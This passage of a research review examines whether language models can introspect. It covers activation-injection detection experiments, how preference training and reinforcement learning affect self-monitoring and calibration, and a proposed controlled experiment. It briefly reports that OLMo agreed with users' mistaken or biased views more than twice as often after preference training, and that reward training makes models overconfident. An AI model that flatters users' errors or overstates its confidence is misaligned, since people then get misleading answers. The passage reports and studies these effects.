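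Singh and colleagues then added a third option, that somebody had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and tended to answer that its activations had been manipulated. Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B, which had also come close to Lindsey's results with two options, failed with three. The researchers conclude that the models' reports are consistent with a general sensitivity to irregularity. *Latent Introspection* provides further evidence for this, since Qwen did about as well when the prompt gave a false description of what had been done to it.

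This is a serious problem for the claim that models know when somebody has tampered with their activity, but less so for the claim that they detect something about their own state. The text in an injection trial is ordinary, so a detector of irregularity can only be responding to what is happening inside the network. A prompt that induces an obsession presumably makes the internal activity unusual too. Similarly, a person who feels dizzy may be unable to tell whether the cause is an illness or a fairground ride, but they aren't wrong about being dizzy. Singh and colleagues accept part of this, noting that a real monitor could represent its states without knowing where they came from. They also think developers could probably train models to tell the two interventions apart.

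Their remaining objection, which is harder to answer, is that even a model that separated injections from strange prompts perfectly might only be following a rule like the one that prints a message when the activations get too large. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only that the model can report an intervention, and they grant that their evidence doesn't establish second-order monitoring. They also haven't tested whether the hidden signal in Qwen distinguishes injections from gaslighting.

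### The December 2026 review

In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of these experiments for Eleos AI, an organisation that studies the possible welfare of AI systems. He reproduced the existing set-ups on a wide range of models. He also examined the relation between accurate answers and models' tendency to deny having mental states, and tested how much of the results various explanations could account for without assuming introspection.

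He calls the results "fairly messy". In open models, other factors can explain much of what looks like metacognitive access. He thinks this generally weakens the case for introspection in language models, though he doesn't claim to have ruled it out. The most promising candidates are models like Claude, but nobody outside the company can alter their activity, so he thinks it is up to researchers with special access to show that their models are different.

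How much this should change someone's view depends partly on what they already believed. Shiller's conclusion assumes that current training is unlikely to produce introspection, as he had argued in his earlier essay. Someone who expects large networks to develop some self-monitoring might accept all his experiments and still see a weak ability among the confounding factors. The circuit in Gemma offers some support for that reading, since it is in an open model and the researchers established it by intervening on the network. However, such a circuit could also produce accurate reports without introspection in any demanding sense.

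Shiller is right about the burden of proof. Llama gets high scores on the original test but fails a simple control, so a high score on that test isn't enough to show that a model detects changes made inside it. Opus 4.1 passed the controls for a bias towards answering "yes", but Lindsey's experiment didn't include anything like the gaslight condition, and outsiders can't add it.

### Noticing a disturbance and having a concept of oneself

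A system can detect an anomaly in its own processing without having a concept of itself, just as an immune system detects foreign cells without having a concept of the body. The experiments give little reason to think that language models use a concept of themselves when they detect such anomalies.

These models have more than a narrow habit. Gemma's detector responds to many different concepts and still works when the question is reworded in several ways. It also connects an internal disturbance to a question about such disturbances, which a mere urge to talk about a concept such as bread wouldn't do. The combined evidence that suppresses the gates is a reasonable candidate for a second-order state. Proust's side of the dispute over metarepresentation might accept it as a primitive form of monitoring, although the model isn't evaluating its performance on any task.

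A model with a general concept of its own states should be able to use it for more than one purpose, but the evidence that models can do this is poor. Reporting an injection, naming it and disowning a supplied word seem to depend on largely different mechanisms. Lindsey says the most prosaic explanation of his results is a collection of separate circuits, each with a narrow function. The model also gets the idea of an injected thought from the prompt. When the prompt doesn't mention it, Opus 4.1 almost never describes an injection as something happening in its own processing. The injection may do little more than lead the model to answer "yes" to the user's question.

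Newer models also lack much ordinary knowledge about themselves. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the hidden instructions that normally tell them. They could identify their family but not their version. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own capabilities. Letting models use the web and write code to test themselves hardly changed their estimates, and most of the changes came from working out how recent their training data was.

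These were quick experiments, and a model can have a concept of itself without knowing its version number, just as someone who has forgotten their own name can still tell that they are confused. The models' failure to learn from the self-tests is harder to reconcile with a usable concept of their own abilities, because a system that had one should be able to revise it after seeing itself succeed. These models had practised very difficult tasks millions of times in reinforcement learning, yet they seemed to judge their abilities mostly by what earlier models could do.

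## At which stage of training does self-monitoring appear?

The models that detected injected thoughts had all been through post-training, so their successes don't show what a passive learner can do. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports the most direct comparison of training stages so far. Macar and colleagues ran the injection test on the base version of Gemma 3 27B and on every published checkpoint of OLMo 3.1 32B.

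### Gemma and OLMo before and after

Base Gemma reported detecting an injected thought on 42.3 percent of trials without one. At all but the highest injection strength, it reported one on 39.5 to 41.7 percent of trials with an injection, so its answers didn't indicate whether a thought had been injected. After post-training, Gemma's hit rate exceeded its false alarm rate by 38.2 percentage points.

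Almost none of what base Gemma's network registered about the injections reached its answers. A greater readiness to say "yes" can't explain its results. If that were the only difference between the models, base Gemma would have the same d′ (the signal detection measure of sensitivity) as the post-trained model, with a lower threshold for saying "yes". The post-trained model gave no false alarms, but if we assume its true rate is 1 percent, its d′ is about 2. With that d′ and a false alarm rate of 42.3 percent, base Gemma should have reported about 97 percent of injections, and it reported far fewer.

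The grading explains only a little of the gap. Incoherent answers counted as failures to detect, and strong injections make answers less coherent. Even if a fifth of base Gemma's answers had failed because they were incoherent, a detection rate of 97 percent would have fallen only to about 77 percent.

The format of the prompt is another possible confound. Base models haven't learned to use a chat template, the fixed layout that marks who is speaking in a conversation, so base Gemma received the conversation as plain text. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, found that the template alone changes how models talk about themselves. With the template, eight open post-trained models gave more disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" and talked less about feelings. Differences between base and post-trained models could therefore come partly from the layout. However, Macar and colleagues also gave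 the post-trained Gemma the conversation as plain text. It detected fewer injections than with the template but still gave no false alarms, so the layout isn't the main reason for base Gemma's failure.

In OLMo, the change happens during preference training. After supervised fine-tuning, hits minus false alarms came to −11.5 points, so the model claimed an injection more often when there was none. Injections could cause a negative score simply by spoiling some of the model's answers. If a model says "yes" on 40 percent of trials whatever happens, and injections spoil a fifth of its answers, the difference is −8 points. After preference training, the figure was +9.8, with almost no false alarms. The model still missed about nine injections in ten, but its claim to have detected one was now evidence that one had occurred.

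In OLMo, reinforcement learning comes after preference training, so the ability appeared before the stage in which the model is rewarded for its own answers. Lindsey also found that trends across the Claude models were sensitive to how Anthropic had post-trained them, but outsiders can't examine those models after each stage of training.

### What in preference training made the difference

Macar and colleagues then trained OLMo's supervised checkpoint further in different ways, each time using the same 5,000 pairs of answers, drawn at random from OLMo's preference data.

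| Further training | Hits minus false alarms (points) |
|---|---|
| Preference training (DPO) | +14.4 ± 1.6 |
| A different objective that also contrasts the two answers | +14.3 ± 1.6 |
| DPO without a frozen copy of the starting model for comparison | +12.8 ± 2.1 |
| DPO with the preferred answer chosen at random | +0.6 ± 2.8 |
| DPO with every pair reversed | −21.8 ± 3.2 |
| Imitating the preferred answers | −13.5 ± 3.6 |
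| Imitating the preferred answers while staying close to the starting model | −15.6 ± 3.6 |
| Imitating the rejected answers | −16.2 ± 3.6 |

The model had to learn from the contrast between a better and a worse answer, and that contrast had to be in a consistent direction throughout. Imitating the preferred answers alone taught it nothing useful for this test. DPO applied directly to base OLMo gave +8.4, so supervised fine-tuning wasn't a necessary first step.

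Training on any single category of pairs gave a positive result, from +3.8 for safety to +14.9 for multilingual data. So the model can't have picked up the skill from just a few conversations about injected thoughts or AI minds.

### Whose answers were they?

It would be easy to read this as evidence for action feedback. Prediction and imitation failed, and the model succeeded once its training involved judgements of better and worse. But the judgements were about other systems' answers. In the version without the frozen copy, the loss for a pair is

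L = −log σ(β[log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)])

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, β a constant, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training pushes the two log-probabilities apart with a force proportional to

1 − σ(β[log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)])

If β is 0.1 and the rejected answer's log-probability is 10 higher than the preferred one's, the force of the correction is 0.73. If it is 10 lower, the force is 0.27. The model gets a bigger correction when it ranks the pair wrongly, so training responds to its current state, as prediction error does. But both answers and the verdict on them were recorded before training began, so the model could not alter them. It is like a student reading pairs of strangers' essays with the better one marked.

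Other models wrote most of the answers in OLMo's preference pairs. Qwen models wrote nearly half of the pairs, and GPT-4.1 picked most of the rest from a pool of open models' answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* lists a further 10,000 pairs of longer conversations, half of which are labeled "self talk". If OLMo itself wrote those 5,000, they make up only about 1.9 percent of the total. The pool might also include earlier OLMo models, whose answers would resemble OLMo's own. Even so, the pairs gave the model no information about how its current answers were turning out.

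The Gemma result is cleaner because the researchers trained base Gemma on pairs that OLMo's developers had compiled for their own model. Hits minus false alarms rose from −2.7 to +4.6.

Action feedback may have reached these models indirectly, since the Qwen model and GPT-4.1 had learned from rewards, and a student model can absorb habits from the answers it learns to prefer. OLMo provides some evidence of this. The 7-billion-parameter version agreed with users' mistaken or biased views more than twice as often after DPO, and the preference pairs from Qwen models contributed more to this than the pairs GPT-4.1 judged. OLMo's new default of denying an injection could therefore be a habit it picked up from Qwen.

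OLMo's hits are harder to explain by copying, because nobody disturbed the network during training, so no pair showed how a disturbed network should answer. OLMo might have copied when to say "no" in general, but the exceptions had to depend on its own activity. In any case, learning from the output of systems that once had feedback is still passive training, just as it is when a base model trains on books by people who have learned from their mistakes.

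The contrast may also have improved the model's accuracy in general, not just its self-monitoring. *Olmo 3* reports that further imitation of a strong model's reasoning made the Think version worse, whereas pairing the same kind of reasoning with weaker attempts made it better. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter Think model's score on a 2025 mathematics competition rose from 57.6 to 62.7 percent. A model that answers questions more accurately in general may also answer the question about injections more accurately, if its network already has the information.

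Action feedback may still matter. The best preference-trained version of base Gemma reached +4.6, while Google's post-trained model reached +38.2, and Macar and colleagues couldn't reproduce the rest of the improvement. Google's recipe included reinforcement learning, which may have contributed. The +4.6 was also the best result from three settings of β, and a setting that worked well for OLMo gave −4.9 with Gemma. Preference training on other models' answers is enough to produce a weak ability to detect injections, but a strong one may need more.

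### Monitoring that a base model doesn't report

The ability to report injections appears during preference training, but the monitoring behind it may have developed earlier. With 5,000 preference pairs in batches of eight, the model received only 625 updates, which changed a small set of added weights and left the original ones fixed. So little training, on text unrelated to injections, seems unlikely to have built a detector from scratch. More plausibly, it connected the model's answers to a sensitivity the model had already gained from learning to predict text.

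Macar and colleagues seem to disagree, since they say that the circuit they found in Gemma is absent from the base model. As part of their evidence, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with its normal value. In the post-trained model, one layer mattered far more than the others for detecting the injection. In base Gemma, no layer stood out. But base Gemma's answers didn't depend on the injection, and this method finds only components that affect the answer, so it would miss a signal that never reached the answer. There is therefore good evidence that base Gemma lacks the complete route from injection to report, but much weaker evidence that it lacks the first part.

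A network can carry such a signal without the signal showing in its answers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found one in Qwen that was strong in the later layers and faded just before the output. But that model was post-trained, and nobody has shown the same thing in a base model.

Macar and colleagues also have evidence that the content of the pairs can change what a model reports. They trained each of five post-trained models on about 1,000 new preference pairs, written by GPT-4.1 mini. In one set, the preferred answer said the model has something that plays the role of a feeling, and the rejected answer denied any such likeness to humans. After this training, all five models detected more injections at a moderate strength, with false alarms close to zero. Pairs that favoured emotional language raised false alarms sharply, and pairs that favoured tentative language had no effect.

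These pairs didn't mention injections or give any information about the network. They removed a reason to answer "no", and accurate reports became more common, as one would expect if the models had been monitoring more than they reported. A model's score therefore depends partly on how readily it talks about inner states, which is one of the complications Shiller examines in his review.

### Predicting one's own words after plain imitation

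Another experiment suggests that some accurate self-reports don't even need a contrast. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to reply to each of 500 ordinary questions with a particular label, drawn from a set of 50 random labels, as its first or second word. They then asked it questions like "What will my first word likely be?", which this training had never included, and found that the model had learned to predict the labels.

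The training was passive because the researchers fixed every label in advance. The labels were random, so the model couldn't have predicted them from what people usually say. In both respects the experiment resembles the one in which models reported random preferences, but here the model has to report a fact about its next word rather than about a character such as Macbeth.

It is less clear that the model was predicting anything. Suppose it has learned to begin its reply to a question about volcanoes with "marble". When someone repeats the question and asks what the first word will be, the old association may make "marble" likely again. The model would then answer correctly by doing what it was supposed to predict. The researchers also restricted its answers to the 50 labels, which made this easier. The second-word version is slightly better evidence, because the model had to start its answer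 with a word that normally comes second, but with so few words to choose from, a strong association could be enough there too.

A simple control would be to ask about somebody else. If the model also answers "marble" when the question is what a French schoolteacher would say first, it has linked the word to volcanoes and not to itself. Naphade and colleagues themselves describe the result as an association. They propose that models come to treat their answers to a prompt as answers to questions about how they would respond to it, and think that this may explain much of the introspection that current models show. If so, it is an ability that a passive learner could easily have, but it takes very little self-knowledge. (Qwen3-8B had also been through post-training before the experiment.)

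They report a second result that might depend on feedback. GPT-5.2 considered moral dilemmas with two options, first at length and then without any visible reasoning. In the second case, the researchers either asked for its choice directly or asked it to predict what it would choose after reasoning. They measured how far each short answer was from the considered one by

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p / q)

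where p gives the probabilities of the two options after reasoning and q gives them without it. If reasoning leads to option A 90 percent of the time, a direct answer of 50 percent is at a distance of 0.37, and a prediction of 80 percent is at a distance of 0.04. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer than its direct answers.

A model trained with rewards has produced many long chains of reasoning and might have learned where they tend to lead, whereas a base model has had no such practice. But the researchers' analysis of Qwen3-32B points to a more ordinary explanation. When asked to predict, the model spread its attention more evenly over the dilemma, which they suggest leads to a more careful reading. If that is right, the request for a prediction worked like advice to think carefully, and the model needed no knowledge of its own habits.

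### Calibration moves the other way

Calibration and the detection of injections develop differently during training, which suggests that self-monitoring is not one ability. Base models are already well calibrated, and post-training often damages their calibration. In a well-known early example from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before post-training and much less well afterwards. Nakkiran and colleagues later found the same pattern in open models, where instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically worsened the calibration of their answers.

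The reward itself explains why this can happen. Suppose a model's evidence about the year of a medieval battle supports four candidates with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If it samples its answer with these probabilities, it will be right with probability

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.3

If the model always gives the first year, it will be right 40 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers therefore moves all the probability onto that year, even though it is wrong 60 percent of the time. Next-token training would penalize this heavily. In reinforcement learning, a penalty for drifting from the starting model limits the overconfidence but doesn't remove the incentive for it.

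In this case, feedback on the model's own answers destroys the match between probability and accuracy that passive training had produced. The network may still contain the original information, and rewards can teach a model to use it. If the model states a confidence c and gets the reward −(c − r)², where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. The effect of feedback on self-knowledge therefore depends on what is rewarded. Yax and colleagues attribute overconfidence partly to training and evaluation that reward a model for always producing an answer.

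A recent measurement shows the opposite error. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) concerns tests of trading strategies on historical data, which are misleading if the model already knows what happened. In a controlled test, GPT-5 answered correctly about 76 percent of the facts but claimed to know only 38 percent, so there were at least 38 percent that it could answer correctly but didn't claim to know. Without the same measurement on GPT-5's base model, we can't tell whether training on prediction left it unable to judge its knowledge accurately or post-training taught it to understate what it knows.

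### Practice without self-knowledge

The models that Variengien tested had received more feedback on their own actions than any others discussed here, yet they seem to have estimated their abilities mostly from what earlier models could do. That evidence is always out of date, because people can write about a model's performance only after the model exists. A model that relied on it would underestimate its abilities, as these did.

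When a model earns a reward in reinforcement learning for proving a hard theorem, the update makes similar proofs more likely in response to similar problems. It doesn't directly make the model more likely to say that it is good at proving theorems. The model could learn to say this indirectly if it used the same internal state to choose a method and to describe its abilities, but the reward doesn't specifically encourage that connection.

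Developers can directly teach a model facts about itself with little data. The supervised training set for *Olmo 3*'s Think version contains about 2.3 million prompts, of which 290 concern Olmo's identity. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the developers also removed answers in which a model identified itself as something other than Olmo. A model trained this way learns to say that it is Olmo by imitating example answers, without needing feedback. Feedback alone would probably not have taught it the name.

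These results count against the idea that action feedback is sufficient for self-knowledge. They are weaker evidence about monitoring. Knowing how capable one is resembles what Proust calls concept-based monitoring. A model might have badly outdated beliefs about its abilities and still notice that its current attempt is going wrong, just as a student who thinks she is bad at mathematics can spot an error in her working. Developers may also have trained the models to be modest about their abilities.

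### The missing experiment

No published comparison changes only whether the model gets feedback on its own outputs. OLMo's training stages differ in who wrote the answers, but also in their data and objectives. The closest precedent for a better design is the kitten carousel experiment, in which one kitten's movements determined what both kittens saw.

Suppose researchers take two different base models, A and B, of similar ability. They let a copy of A write two answers to each of many problems, have a fixed rule pick the better answer, and use DPO to train the copy on these pairs. After every few hundred updates, the copy writes new answers, so that its training reflects how it now behaves. A copy of B receives exactly the same pairs at the same moments, but has no influence on them. The researchers then repeat everything with B as the writer. Let S(i, j) be how well model i monitors itself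 after training on answers by model j. The effect of learning from one's own outputs is

½[S(A, A) − S(A, B) + S(B, B) − S(B, A)]

If A writes more instructive answers, S(A, A) and S(B, A) both rise, and the increases cancel out. If A is better at monitoring, S(A, A) and S(A, B) both rise, and those increases also cancel out. The remaining difference is the benefit of having produced the answers oneself. The two models must be different because an exact copy of A would start with the same tendencies, so A's answers would in effect be its own. Even with this design, a model usually assigns a higher probability to its own answers than to another model's, so the researchers would also have to select some pairs to which both models assign about the same probability.

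Preference training changes how models answer questions such as "Do you detect an injected thought?", so their answers can't serve as the measure of monitoring. Researchers could instead inject many concepts and train a simple classifier on the activity in later layers to distinguish disturbed trials from normal ones. Because a classifier can learn to recognise the pattern for a particular concept, such as bread, if that pattern is still present in those layers, it would have to succeed on concepts left out of its training and on reversed patterns. Success would suggest that the network converts very different disturbances into a common signal. The injections would also need to leave the overall size of the activity unchanged, since the classifier might otherwise detect only a change in size.

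Even then, the researchers might have found a signal that the model never uses, which is the problem of Nelson and Narens's powerless spy. To check, they could give the model a worksheet in which solvers sometimes mark an item to come back to, and strengthen or weaken the signal while keeping the text the same. If the signal is involved in control, the model should mark more items when the signal is stronger, even on problems unlike those used to find it. The test works on base models as well as post-trained ones, because it only requires continuing a worksheet.
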